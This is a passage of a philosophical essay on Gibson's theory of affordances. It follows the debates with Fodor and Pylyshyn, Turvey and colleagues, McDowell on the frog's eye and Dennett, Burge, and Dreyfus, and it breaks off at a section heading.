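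The figures need some caution. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define the boundary between possible and impossible actions in very different ways. Some studies use the smallest doorway a person can get through, and others use the highest barrier that makes a person duck. Franchak and Adolph prefer to ask how likely an attempt is to succeed. People also turn their shoulders for reasons other than the width of the gap. When they walk through several misaligned gaps, they sometimes turn their shoulders at ones they could have walked through without turning, probably to keep to a straighter path.

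Bumblebees behave rather like Warren and Whang's walkers. Sridhar Ravi flew bees of different sizes through gaps and found that, whatever their size, they began to turn sideways when a gap was less than about twice their wingspan. Turning makes a bee narrower because its body is only half as long as its wingspan. Flying bees can't use eye height above the ground to supply the scale, but before a narrow gap they hover and swing from side to side, making about two passes at the wider gaps and ten at the narrowest.

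Warren shows how this could help. A hovering body accelerates sideways in proportion to how far it tilts, so a bee's tilt and the time since it began to swing determine its sideways speed. That speed and the rate at which the gap's two edges shift across the bee's view determine the gap's width. The equation shows that the information is available, and the swinging is some evidence that bees use it, but nobody has yet shown that altering the information causes bees to make mistakes, as the raised floor did with people.

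Experiments with infants show how much animals may have to learn to perceive affordances. The infants who refused to cross the glass in Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk's visual cliff experiment could already crawl, so the experiment could not show whether experience of crawling had made them wary. The psychologist Karen Adolph instead tested infants on slopes, with an adult ready to catch them. Infants who had only just begun to crawl plunged down slopes far too steep for them. Over weeks of crawling, they became better at judging which slopes they could manage. But when they began to walk, they set off down impossible slopes again, including ones they had learned to avoid as crawlers. Their abilities had changed, so they had to learn again how the look of a slope related to what they could do.

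### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1981 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the inference view in *How Direct Is Visual Perception?*, which Noe and Thompson reprint. They begin by arguing that Gibson's theory, as he states it, can explain anything. The art historian Bernard Berenson was very good at telling, just by looking, whether a painting was a genuine Leonardo. All genuine Leonardos share the property of having been painted by Leonardo. If perceiving something is picking up a property that all such things share, we can say that Berenson recognised Leonardos by picking up that property. We can explain how people recognise shoes in the same way. These explanations are worthless, and Gibson would have rejected them, but he needs a principle that excludes them.

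Fodor and Pylyshyn look in Gibson's book for a limit on which properties animals can pick up. Gibson might limit pickup to ecological properties, the ones that matter at the scale of animal life, but this excludes nothing because he seems to count as ecological whatever animals can perceive. He might instead limit it to what people notice first, such as that a thing is for sitting on, but this would exclude the texture gradients and flow patterns that his theory also requires people to pick up, which took careful experiments to discover. Fodor and Pylyshyn think it more promising to limit pickup to properties that figure in laws. They doubt that this will help Gibson, because edible things come in all shapes and colours, and there seems to be no law about how edible things as such reflect light.

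Fodor and Pylyshyn propose that vision picks up only certain properties of light. Light and surfaces are correlated, so in principle either could be evidence about the other, and we have to break the correlation to find out which one vision depends on. In a dark room the furniture is still there, but nobody can see it. A hologram can produce the right light without the furniture, and people then seem to see furniture. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the eye responds to the light and that people have to infer the furniture. Warren and Whang's raised-floor experiment is of the same kind, although they used it to support Gibson. The opening stayed the same while the angles changed, and people's judgements followed the angles.

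Gibson agreed that animals see surfaces by means of light. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that he then has to explain how an animal gets from the light to the surface. He says that it picks up the information in the light, but as they read him, light carries information about a surface just by being correlated with it. An eye can respond to an angle or a rate of growth, but not to the fact that such angles generally go with a certain sort of surface, because that is a fact about many cases. They argue that to use the correlation, the animal must represent it and draw an inference from it, and they know of no other proposal for how the animal could use it.

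This last step doesn't seem to follow, because a mechanism can exploit a correlation without representing it. Honeybees, for example, stay in the middle of a corridor by keeping the two walls streaming past at the same speed. Warren reports that when experimenters moved the stripes on one wall, the bees shifted towards the side with the slower flow until the two speeds were equal again. This rule works because nearer walls stream past faster, but a bee needn't represent that fact to use it. Warren and Andrew Duchon got a mobile robot to avoid obstacles by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that something inside the animal must connect the light with what the animal does, but they have not shown that the connection must be an inference from premises.

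Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that the light that actually causes someone to see something often fits more than one scene. Their best example comes from hearing. If an experimenter replaces the "t" in a recording of the word "determine" with a cough, listeners hear the whole word, with a cough in the background. With the same cough in the middle of "escape", they hear a "k". Gibson usually responded to such cases by saying that a creature free to explore would discover the truth, and listeners can indeed hear what is really there if someone slows down the tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that a theory of perception must still explain what the listeners heard the first time. That seems right, and the listeners' knowledge of English is presumably part of the explanation.

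Fodor and Pylyshyn do agree with Gibson, though, on the important point that seeing movement need not require memory and comparison. Many earlier theorists thought it must, because they assumed that the eye registers only the brightness of separate points at separate instants, an assumption Fodor and Pylyshyn see no reason to accept. A speedometer responds to speed without comparing two remembered positions, and an animal might respond just as simply to patterns that extend over space and time. Their argument doesn't rule out that tau is such a pattern.

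Fodor and Pylyshyn's final objection is that Gibson has no account of seeing something as something. In their example, Smith is lost at sea on a foggy night when the sky clears and he sees the Pole Star. If he sees it as the Pole Star, he knows which way is north and makes for port. If he takes it for a firefly, or for just another star, he is as lost as before. He sees the same star in each case, so what he does depends on what he takes it to be. Cognitive psychologists explain this by saying that people can represent one object in different ways. Gibson wanted to do without representations, so he cannot give this explanation.

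### The appeal to ecological laws

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied the same year that Fodor and Pylyshyn were trying to explain perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that the man on the white horse is the Lone Ranger, while Gibson was trying to explain how animals adjust their activity to their surroundings. Nobody supposes that a runner must first stand in some relation to an image of the ground in order to run on it, and Turvey and his colleagues saw no more reason to suppose this about seeing the ground. They accepted that people make inferences but wanted to keep these separate from perception.

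Turvey and his colleagues argued mainly that affordances can figure in laws after all, because a law need not hold everywhere. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* reports their example of the shark. Living things produce weak electric fields that vary partly in time with their breathing. In the waters where sharks live, a field of this type and something edible occur together by law, even if one can occur without the other elsewhere. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* explains, Turvey and his colleagues held that the affordance, the feature of the environment and the pattern all correspond one-to-one. A shark that detects the field would therefore perceive that there is something to eat.

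This is a good answer to the claim that edible things are too varied to appear in laws. They are varied, but there may still be a law about what is edible for sharks in the sea. It also lets Gibson exclude the worthless explanation of Berenson's skill. No law connects Leonardo's having painted a picture with the light it reflects, since a perfect forgery would reflect the same light.

It does less to answer the argument from the hologram. The biologist Adrianus Kalmijn buried electrodes that produced a field like that of a hidden fish, and sharks attacked them. Turvey and his colleagues can say that electrodes are not part of a shark's normal surroundings, just as metal spheres are not part of an electric fish's. That explains why sharks can usually rely on the field, but their sense organs still respond to the field, not the food. Perhaps both sides are right, since organs in the shark's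 snout respond to electric fields and the shark uses those organs to find fish. The difference between what an animal does and what its parts do is also central to McDowell's later defence of Gibson against David Marr and Dennett.

Turvey and his colleagues also argued that the inference view cannot explain where inferences come from. To infer from the light that there is an obstacle ahead, an animal must already have the concept of an obstacle. It cannot have acquired every such concept by inference, because each inference would have required other concepts. Natural selection seems to solve this problem, but it favours neither side. If animals whose brains happened to respond to light in suitable ways left more offspring, their descendants could be born with the right connections even though no ancestor inferred them. A follower of Gibson can use the same history to explain why animals are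 sensitive to invariants.

The two positions come quite close together here. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss Shimon Ullman's result that if an object is rigid, its three-dimensional shape follows from how enough points on it move in the image. They suggest that vision may contain built-in processes that exploit such facts and run in the same way whatever the animal believes. They call such a process inference because it gets from light to surfaces by way of simpler features, whereas a follower of Gibson would call it the detection of an invariant. Fodor and Pylyshyn propose some tests. For instance, if people's expectations change what they see, then they are not simply detecting something. But they admit that a process unaffected by expectations could still be made up of inferences, so steady and accurate judgements about stairs or gaps do not settle how people make them.

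This leaves the question of seeing something as something, which Turvey and his colleagues discuss using the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on tidal shores. At low tide the plants' stems get in its way as it moves around, but when the incoming water touches it, it heads for the nearest stem and climbs. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the snail must represent the stem first as an obstacle and then as something to climb. Turvey and his colleagues say that the stem really has both properties and that the snail can perceive either. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to this kind of explanation. If the same stems both block the way and can be climbed, light that is correlated with one property is also correlated with the other, so it cannot explain why the snail responds to one and not the other.

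The touch of the water may be enough to explain the snail's behaviour. Smith's mistake is harder to explain this way. When he takes the Pole Star for a firefly, he isn't responding to some further property of the star, because the star isn't a firefly. If a periwinkle crept towards a painted stripe as the tide came in, we would have to ask whether it had mistaken the stripe for something it could climb, or whether stripes and stems simply have the same effect on periwinkles.

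## How does McDowell use Gibson to explain what animals perceive?

In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), McDowell distinguishes a frog from its eye. He argues that Gibson's critics mistook remarks about what animals do for remarks about the machinery inside them. Most of the paper is about Dennett, though, and the frog example comes from experiments that Dennett had mentioned.

### What the frog's eye responds to

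Earlier researchers had mostly tested frogs' eyes with small spots of light, because they assumed that the eye sends the brain a rough copy of the light falling on it. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the eye picks out particular patterns, so they also showed their frogs things a frog would eat or flee from. They laid each frog on a cork platform, put a metal hemisphere fourteen inches across in front of its eye, and used magnets to move objects over the inside of the hemisphere. As the objects moved, an electrode recorded signals from single fibres of the optic nerve.

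They found four main groups of fibres. One responded to sharp edges, moving or still, one only to moving edges, and one to dimming. The fourth, which they thought the most remarkable, responded to small dark objects. Each fibre in this group covers a patch of the frog's view, perhaps 7 degrees wide. It responds when a small dark object enters the patch, and keeps responding if the object stops there. These fibres respond to curved or pointed outlines but not to straight ones, so a dark square 8 degrees wide got a good response when it entered corner first and none when it entered side first.

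The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and these fibres did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibres again did not respond. The experimenters were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

That name may overstate what the fibres detect. The objects were all about seven inches from the eye, where a fly an eighth of an inch long takes up about one degree of the view. A ten-inch bird nearly fifty feet away takes up the same angle, and the recordings do not show whether a fibre would respond to it differently.

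### Does the eye inform the brain or the frog?

The title of the frog study, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, describes one part of a frog as informing another. In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), Dennett preferred Michael Arbib's suggestion that we speak of what the eye tells the frog. Dennett explained that when psychologists talk about information in a nervous system, they usually mean the content an event has for the whole animal. He thought this content depends on what the event does in the animal, which in turn depends on how the animal's parts are put together.

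Dennett introduced the word "sub-personal" in 1969 for explanations that divide a person into parts and describe what the parts do. An experiment he discusses shows why we need the word. People wearing headphones attended to a voice in one ear that spoke ambiguous sentences, such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack." A voice in the other ear told some of them that the man extinguished the lantern. They could not report what this second voice had said, but they tended to take "put out" to mean "extinguished". Something in them had evidently processed the meaning of the second voice's words, although it would be odd to say that they had heard what it said.

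Philosophers still disagree about how to draw the distinction between the personal and the sub-personal. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends Dennett's original version and complains that much later work has lost sight of it. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) treats it as a distinction between representations of the world, such as explanations, rather than between things in the world. If that is right, a personal and a sub-personal explanation could in principle be about the same event.

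McDowell sees nothing wrong with the original title. To say that the eye tells the brain something is a metaphor for what passes between two parts of an animal. We cannot simply extend it to the whole animal, because it describes communication between the parts, not communication with the frog. Dennett explains how the extension could work for people. In his model, the perceptual systems send their results to a short-term memory, which supplies a component that controls speech, and people are conscious of what they could report in this way. But nobody thinks that frogs have anything like this. If the frog's eye sends the part that controls its movements a signal that there is something bug-like on the left, we still have to explain why the frog has learned anything.

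McDowell suspects that the word "sub-personal" leads people to overlook this question. The word was supposed to separate the whole creature from its parts, and a frog is as much a whole creature as a person is. But because a frog isn't a person, nothing about it is personal, so people can easily assume that the signal to its movement system and the frog's learning about the bug must be the same thing.

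McDowell adds that if people perceive by having access to content inside them, frogs should too. A frog would then learn about a fly by inspecting its own insides, which he calls ludicrous. I think this is too quick as a reply to Dennett, who was modeling consciousness. Dennett could say that a frog learns about a fly when the signal from its eye controls what the whole frog does, without the frog inspecting anything. McDowell needs a separate argument against that view, and he offers one later in the paper.

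### Two controls on what a frog can learn

McDowell thinks two considerations limit what we can say a frog learns by looking. The first is what a creature would have to be informed of to live in the frog's environment exactly as competently as frogs do. The second is whether a creature with eyes and nerves that work like a frog's could become informed of it.

McDowell holds that a frog catching flies learns at most that there is a bug-like object at a certain place. An observer may at first say that the frog sees bugs, but the study of its eye shows that it reacts in the same way to any small moving speck. Learning where bug-like objects are is enough for the frog's purposes, because most such objects near a pond are bugs. McDowell sees no reason to credit the frog with less, since we would then be saying that it is not in touch with its environment at all.

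The way frogs live is enough to rule out saying that they learn, by looking, that something is food. Frogs starve among motionless food, so a creature that recognised food as such would be more competent than a frog. McDowell does not discuss theories of function here, so he leaves open whether a state's biological function could still make it about flies or food.

McDowell underrates the frog's eye when he says that it hardly processes information at all. An eye that ignores a waving photograph but responds to a fly moving across the photograph does more than react to specks. By his own standard, we should probably say that the frog learns of a small dark thing moving separately from its background. This doesn't damage his argument, because he says that the distinction between the frog and its parts doesn't depend on how much processing the parts do.

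It is less clear what McDowell should say about mistakes. On his account, a frog that snaps at an experimenter's pellet has not made one, because the pellet really is a bug-like object. A mistake would require a case with no object at all, such as when an experimenter stimulates the optic nerve electrically and the frog snaps at empty air. McDowell says that the frog is in direct touch with something outside it "if all goes well", and here it has not gone well. But he doesn't say in the paper whether the frog is in a state that wrongly represents an object or has merely failed to become informed of one.

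### Real content and "as if" content

McDowell's main claim in the paper is that only the whole animal literally deals with content. He suggests a second metaphor, in which the environment tells the frog things by making its features apparent to a creature with a frog's eyes. This metaphor reflects a literal truth, that the frog becomes informed. He thinks the metaphor of the eye telling the brain things reflects no such truth, because the brain does not become informed of anything, although it is extremely useful to describe it as if it did.

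His reason is that the parts inside an animal respond only to the physical form of the signals that reach them. Old office machines likewise sorted punched cards by the positions of the holes, whether a hole stood for someone's age or the price of a coat. Dennett called such a system a syntactic engine, as opposed to a semantic engine, which responds to what things mean. McDowell agrees that brains are syntactic engines. The frog's visual system doesn't know that there is a fly outside, or even that light is reaching the eye.

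McDowell says that animals, by contrast, are semantic engines. Because a frog lives competently in its environment, as all animals do more or less well, it makes sense to say that the frog becomes informed of things. Its eyes put it in touch with moving things around it, so for the frog they are ways of collecting information rather than processors of it.

McDowell does not think the "as if" descriptions are idle or arbitrary. If we opened up an animal and found only uniform jelly, its competence would be a complete mystery. We need to find structure inside it, and nobody knows how to connect that structure with the animal's behaviour except by describing the structure as if it interpreted signs. The facts also limit these descriptions, since experiments on frogs showed that we can describe their eyes as interpreting much less than one might have guessed.

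According to McDowell, the machinery enables the animal to be in touch with its environment, but being in touch does not consist in the machinery. A chess player needs a working arm, or some substitute for one, to castle. Facts about muscles explain how the player is able to castle, but not what castling is, because that depends on the rules of chess. In the same way, facts about the optic nerve explain how a frog can learn about flies, but not what it is for a frog to learn something.

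McDowell argues that an animal's dealings with content can't consist in access to content inside it, because there is only "as if" content there. If real content depended on that, we could no longer make sense of the idea that anything has content. He thinks this is what happened to Dennett, who wrote that the workings of our brains permit others to interpret us as semantic engines, whereas McDowell would say that they enable us to be semantic engines.

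McDowell's argument would presumably not trouble Dennett, who doesn't believe in any fact about content beyond what the best interpretation says. But even someone who does believe in such a fact could resist the argument. A house consists of bricks although no brick is a house, and an animal with real content might likewise consist of parts without any. McDowell's argument works against explaining an animal's content by content inside it, but not against explaining that content by causes, structure and history, provided that the explanation never describes the parts as having content. Theories of biological function try to give such an explanation.

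### Seeing a cat

The same should be true of people as of frogs, and McDowell devotes much of the paper to Dennett's account of human seeing. Dennett compares seeing to having a presentiment, like the sudden feeling that someone is looking over your shoulder. With a presentiment, you have access to the thought but not to what produced it. It occurs to Dennett that there are pages in front of him, and he thinks this differs from an ordinary presentiment only because so many related thoughts come before and after it.

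McDowell replies that this leaves out the thing we see. If I look at a cat, I can judge that *that* cat is asleep, and my judgement is about the particular animal in front of me. I could learn from a presentiment only that a cat with a certain appearance and position is asleep, which would be just as true of another cat that fitted the description.

McDowell thinks it would not help if the visual system added that a cat caused the message. The visual system can't distinguish inputs that come from cats from identical inputs that come from something else, so it would have to add the same note every time, and the note would be uninformative. He also draws on Hume and Kant to argue that if no experience ever amounted to an encounter with an object, experience could never give us a good reason to believe in objects. Some philosophers would answer that objects are the best explanation of our experiences.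 McDowell replies briefly that this misses Hume's point.

McDowell and Dennett also disagree about where the detail of a visual scene is. When we look at a room, we seem to see much more than we could describe. Dennett says the extra detail is in short-term memory, while McDowell says it is in the room. In a later chapter of the collection that reprints McDowell's paper, Dana Ballard describes experiments that favour McDowell. Viewers looked at pictures that changed while their eyes were moving. About 30 per cent failed to report that a huge green parrot had turned crimson, and none reported that a bunch of bananas now pointed the other way. People seem to keep less detail in their heads than they think. But the experiments are also awkward for McDowell, because it is hard to say that viewers were fully in touch with the parrot's colour if they did not notice it change.

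### The artificial intelligence inside us

The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is supposed to have accused a colleague of believing that human intelligence is artificial intelligence. McDowell says this is almost right, because there is artificial intelligence inside us, where "artificial" means fake. In his view, our brains understand nothing, but describing them as if they did helps explain how creatures made of ordinary matter can be intelligent.

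John Searle claimed that we are all brains in vats, with our skulls as the vats. McDowell agrees that our brains are in vats of bone, and concludes that we must not identify ourselves with them. It makes no difference to a brain whether bone or glass surrounds it, or what is on the other side. So McDowell says that if a scientist built a brain in a glass vat and made it go through everything an ordinary brain goes through when someone thinks, that alone would give us no reason to believe there was a mind in the vat.

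Many people feel that it would at least seem to a brain in a vat that it was thinking. McDowell answers that we might as well suppose things seem some way to an electronic calculator. I doubt this would persuade anyone who didn't already agree with him. The brain is doing just what ours do when things seem some way to us, and the calculator isn't, so his opponents have a reason to treat the two differently.

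McDowell allows that a brain in a vat might be different if it once belonged to a living person, because memory could give the person's point of view "a tenuous foothold" there. That seems sensible, but it means that a creature's past can be enough for it to have thoughts, even when it isn't dealing with its environment at the time. A defender of McDowell should say the same about someone who is asleep and dreaming.

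### How this answers Gibson's critics

McDowell credits his description of what senses are for an animal to Gibson, citing Gibson's 1966 book, *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*. Gibson had insisted that perceiving is picking up information, not processing it. David Marr, who founded the computational approach to vision, thought this showed that Gibson had badly underestimated how hard it is to detect the constant features of the world from changing light. Dennett said that Gibson treated the visual system as "a hunk of wonder tissue", as if it could detect these features by magic.

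McDowell thinks these complaints would be fair if Gibson had been describing the visual system's inner workings, since only light reaches the eye and some process must turn it into behaviour. But perceiving is something the whole animal does. A frog sees a moving speck without inferring it from clues about light, even if it helps us to describe parts of its brain as though they made that inference. So Gibson can be right about what the frog perceives while Marr is right about how its visual system works.

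McDowell also points out that Marr misread Gibson. At the beginning of his 1966 book, Gibson says that the unanswered question about the senses is how we get constant perceptions from constantly changing sensations. Marr thought Gibson was stating the problem that a theory of vision must solve, but Gibson was describing how things look to the theorists he was about to reject, since he did not believe that perception is based on sensations.

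This is a good defence of Gibson, though it concedes more than some of his followers would like. McDowell admits that Gibson sometimes seems to deny that information processing has any part in describing the senses. Ecological psychologists who think that animals control their movements without internal models do deny it, and they are making a claim about the machinery. The distinction between an animal and its parts does not support that claim, and McDowell could accept Marr's account of the machinery if it proved correct in every detail.

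The defence also leaves out much of the theory of affordances. McDowell's paper doesn't use the word "affordance", and his frog is informed only that something bug-like is at a certain place, not that it is good to eat or within reach of its tongue. Gibson would say that the frog sees something it can catch. McDowell asks how a frog lives and what its eyes can do, and the answers might allow this, because frogs do need to know what they can reach. But he doesn't argue for it, and he discussed affordances in human life elsewhere.

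### Competent living and survival

McDowell says that the whole animal lives more or less competently in its environment, and that this is the background against which it makes sense to say that the animal becomes informed of things. He also says that we are semantic engines because we relate to the environment directly. He does not define that relation by what it does for survival, nor does he say that the frog's state is about a bug-like object because it helps the frog to survive, though the paper could easily be read that way. He mentions an animal's "needs or goals" once, while explaining that we have to describe its control mechanism as if the mechanism directed behaviour to suit them.

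To conclude from this that aboutness consists in helping a creature cope, we would have to move from animals to their states, since McDowell credits the frog with content and denies it to the frog's parts. We would also have to explain what competence is for. A frog's competence at catching flies keeps it alive, but a gull playing with a stick in the wind is also competent, and its play may not help it survive.

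A stronger claim is that each state gets its content from what it contributes. If competence is just the background, a frog can be informed of something useless to it, such as a leaf drifting past out of reach, because it is the sort of animal that uses its eyes to find its way around. On the stronger claim, either the frog isn't informed about the leaf or its state is useful in some indirect way. To conclude that *only* coping creatures have content, one would also need an argument that nothing else could provide the background, and McDowell doesn't give one.

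### Does perceptual science find content inside us?

The philosopher Tyler Burge has repeatedly attacked McDowell for ignoring the science of perception. Burge does not accept that the perceptual system is merely a syntactic engine. According to *Burge on perception and representation*, a blog report of his views, he doubts that we could say which perceptual states are of the same type without mentioning what they represent. Judgements of distance make this plausible. The brain can place a tree ten metres away by using the difference between the two eyes' views, or by using what the tree hides and what hides the tree. Scientists may group the resulting states together because they all represent the same distance. Without mentioning distance, we might find it hard to see what the states have in common.

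McDowell (2013), in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, answers that he and Burge mean different things by "perceptual system". Burge includes states of the whole individual, while McDowell means a smaller system inside the individual that produces those states. He maintains that this smaller system is a syntactic engine. He does not object to saying that it computes, but he holds that computing, in the primary sense, is something people learn to do and do with understanding. When we say that a visual system computes, we extend the word and keep only part of its meaning. He now thinks that calling such uses metaphorical was "perhaps unduly provocative".

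This concession is larger than it looks, because if we keep part of the meaning of "compute" when we extend the word, perhaps we also keep part of the meaning of "represent", and that part might include the possibility of being right or wrong. McDowell could still say that the standard of correctness comes from the animal. When the drinks machine in Panama accepts an American quarter, that is a mistake only because of what its owners want. Similarly, an estimate of distance in the brain might be mistaken only because the animal needs to know how far away things are. On this view there would be content inside us, but it would derive from the life of the whole creature. I think this is more plausible than saying there is no content there.

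Burge's main charge concerns illusions. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, explains it with the case of someone in a desert who sees an oasis one day and a mirage on another, with the same light reaching their eyes both times. Burge says that perceptual scientists assume the same stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state, as long as the perceiver's psychology is the same and nothing interferes. If so, the oasis and the mirage produce the same type of state. But McDowell is a disjunctivist, so he thinks successful perceptions differ in kind from illusions. On his view, the person takes in a fact about the desert only when they see the oasis.

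Goldhaber replies that we can classify the same things in more than one way. A perfect forgery and a genuine banknote are the same type of object to a chemist and different types to a bank, and neither is mistaken. Scientists who study vision classify perceptual states by how the visual system produces them, while McDowell classifies them by whether they put someone in a position to know something. McDowell says he never denied that the two cases have something in common.

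Burge had already rejected the idea that the science is irrelevant to McDowell's classification, saying that it shows unfamiliarity with the science and a serious misunderstanding of it. Subotić (2023) takes up Burge's attack on another disjunctivist, John Campbell, whom Goldhaber had not set out to defend. Burge himself distinguishes perceptions from mere sensory states by saying that perceptions have conditions under which they are accurate, but *Burge on perception and sensation* (2016) argues that he has not made his case.

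I think Goldhaber is right that there is no contradiction, but the reply leaves open what the frog's state represents when there is no fly. If the experimenter produces exactly the signals that a fly would have produced, the frog shoots out its tongue in exactly the same way. The shared signals explain why the tongue moves in both cases, while the presence of a fly in only one of them explains why only that frog has found out where a fly is. We still need to know what the second frog's state represents before we can say that the frog is *wrong* about something and not just unlucky.

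### Does competence depend on content?

Another objection is that McDowell reverses the order of explanation. We normally explain a frog's competence at catching flies by saying that it sees where they are. If that explanation is right, this competence can't be what makes the frog informed about where the flies are.

McDowell has a fairly good answer. He says that competent living is the background against which it makes sense to call the frog informed, not that being informed consists in being competent, and he looks to the machinery inside the frog to explain its competence. But his questions about how frogs live and how their eyes work help us find out what a frog is informed of only if we already assume that it is informed of something. We could ask the same questions about the robot that avoided obstacles by comparing how fast things streamed past on either side. To steer as well as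 it does, it would have to be informed of which side is closer, and its cameras are good enough for that. We could even ask them about a Venus flytrap, which catches flies without having a brain.

The account therefore depends on what it is to inhabit an environment, which McDowell doesn't define. He says that all animal life is a matter of inhabiting an environment more or less competently. He may think that no definition is needed, since when we consider how frogs live, we find nothing mysterious in the idea that a frog is in touch with its surroundings. That is true of frogs, but we have no such settled view of flytraps and robots.

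### Does the argument rule out machines?

The fact that a computer is a syntactic engine, manipulating symbols only according to their form, does not show that no machine can be informed of anything. Someone might use McDowell's paper to argue otherwise, but a frog's brain is also a syntactic engine, so the same argument would show that a frog knows nothing. The argument fails for the frog because the brain is not the whole frog, and we would have to allow that a robot's processor is not the whole robot either.

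Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, says that the best reason to think robots might one day be conscious is that we are conscious and "are a sort of robot ourselves". McDowell could reject this by denying that robots live in an environment as people and frogs do. But he can't object just because robots contain computers. In his 2013 reply to Burge, he says that many systems that can be described computationally are merely syntactic engines, but not all, because people can compute too.

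The calculator and the brain in the vat show that McDowell would not take a machine's internal processing alone, however closely it resembled ours, as a reason to think that anything was going on in its mind. A robot that finds its way around a building differs because it has surroundings and deals with them more or less well. McDowell could deny that the robot is informed of anything by adding that only a living thing can inhabit an environment, but he doesn't argue for that in the paper.

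## Is human awareness of the world more than coping with an environment?

McDowell's frog becomes informed about bug-like things because it lives competently in its surroundings. People live competently in theirs too, and the frog argument does not explain how people differ from frogs. McDowell argues in Lecture VI of *Mind and World*, published the same year, that an animal without reason or language lives in an environment, whereas people live in a world.

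### Environment and world

The distinction comes from *Truth and Method* (1960) by the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. In the passages that Marino (2015) quotes in *Aesthetics, Metaphysics, Language*, Gadamer says that every living thing has an environment, but that other animals are embedded in theirs and would remain just as dependent on it if they wandered over the whole earth. People can take up "a free, distanced orientation" towards their surroundings without going anywhere, which Gadamer thinks is possible only in language.

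In McDowell's version, an animal's needs turn its surroundings into a series of problems and opportunities. A thirsty deer comes to a pond and drinks. A thirsty walker may drink too, but she can also think that the pond is shallower than it was last year, or that it would still be there if no animal ever visited it. Neither thought helps her get water, but both are about how things are, whether or not that matters to her needs.

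The deer and the walker are at the same pond, so an environment and a world are not two places. Gibson held that all animals share one environment, but McDowell uses "environment" to mean the surroundings as a creature deals with them when it cannot think about them as such. He denies deer "Kantian freedom", the ability to make up one's own mind about what to believe and do, but he does not conclude that they are automata.

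### Second nature and reasons

Nobody is born with this freedom. McDowell describes human infants as "mere animals, distinctive only in their potential", who become thinkers as they grow up among people who talk. He calls the result second nature, meaning capacities that are natural to an adult but acquired through upbringing. Someone from Lisbon, for example, speaks Portuguese naturally but had to learn it as a child.

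McDowell uses second nature to explain how reason can be part of nature. Scientists explain an event by bringing it under laws, as when they say that a pond froze because the temperature fell. We explain Anna's belief that the ice is safe differently, by saying that she saw a neighbour drive a car across it. The neighbour's drive is her reason, and a reason, unlike a fall in temperature, can be good or bad. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described this as placing a belief in "the logical space of reasons". Some philosophers try to reduce reasons to laws, and others end up with a power of reason that seems to come from outside nature. McDowell thinks we can avoid both by remembering how children grow up. A child who learns a language also learns what counts as a reason for what, such as thin ice for keeping off the pond, and this is a normal part of how human animals mature.

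Other animals respond to reasons too, in a sense. A dog that runs from danger has a good reason to run, but it cannot ask whether the danger is reason enough. A person can, and McDowell calls this responsiveness to reasons *as such*. It doesn't require deliberation. *Agent and Person* quotes the example of someone following a trail who turns right at a crossing because a signpost points that way. The only thing that shows she acted for a reason may be that she can say afterwards, "There was a signpost pointing to the right."

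McDowell treats perception similarly, because he wants what we see to be able to give us reasons for what we believe. When Anna sees that the pond has frozen, she takes in the same thing she goes on to believe. McDowell thinks her experience has conceptual content, which is content a creature can have only if it has the concepts we would use to state it. Anna's seeing draws on her concepts without her deciding to apply them, much as an English speaker who overhears a remark on a bus can't help understanding it.

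McDowell wants to avoid the mistake that Sellars named the Myth of the Given. This is the idea that something in experience can justify a belief even though it has no conceptual form. A blow to the head might cause Anna to believe that the pond has frozen, but it would give her no reason to believe it. McDowell thinks that an experience without concepts wouldn't give her a reason either.

### A hole in the wall

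Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, attacked this view in a presidential address to American philosophers in 2005. In the published version, *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (Dreyfus, 2006), he asked how perception could be conceptual "all the way out" when we seem to share basic perceptual capacities with infants and higher animals. He argued that beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to the situation, without concepts. He accused McDowell of escaping the Myth of the Given only to accept a "Myth of the Mental", the view that everything we can make sense of is conceptual. Dreyfus had a Given of his own, which he described as "nonconceptual but not bare" (quoted in *Battle of Myths*, 2019). It already has meaning for us because things draw us towards them or put us off.

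McDowell replied in "What Myth?" (2007) that Dreyfus had misunderstood what he meant by reason. Dreyfus had assumed that a rational agent stands back from a situation and applies general rules to it. McDowell had argued against that view for years, and in his next paper Dreyfus apologised for the mistake.

The more important part of the reply concerns what people share with other animals. If a cat and a woman both go through a hole in a wall, we can describe both as responding to an opening that affords passage. Dreyfus seemed to argue that since cats have this skill and are not rational, it cannot involve reason in people either. McDowell calls this the quick argument and denies that it is valid. The description can be true of both without being the whole truth about the woman, whose response may still be "the human being's rationality at work".

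In the experiments on gaps, the same sort of rule describes when people and bumblebees turn sideways to fit through. A person can also say that the gap looked narrow, and might have gone round if a notice had warned of wet paint, but we can't tell from the rule whether a creature has these abilities.

For the woman, the size of the hole is a fact. She can measure it, mention it to a neighbour, work out that a fox must have come in that way, or decide that she ought not to go through because the garden isn't hers. McDowell says that affordances can be "data" for a person's rationality. In a second reply to Dreyfus the same year, he added that the fact that the hole is a certain size can itself draw her to it. If she wants to get out of the garden, she can be aware of the hole's size and feel invited to go through it at the same time.

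Dreyfus did not accept this. As Masters explains the disagreement, McDowell thinks that we are open to facts, including the fact that water affords drinking, while Dreyfus thinks that we are open to affordances as they solicit us to act. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) says that a solicitation is more than an affordance plus a desire. The door affords going out whatever we are doing, but our hand feels the pull of the doorknob only as we are about to leave. He added that the cat and the woman normally just go through the hole without experiencing it *as* an opening.

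This doesn't show that McDowell is wrong about the hole. The woman may climb through without thinking about its width and still answer at once, if asked, that it looked big enough. The two philosophers need to settle whether she is reporting something she had already taken in or something she has only now worked out.

### Absorbed coping

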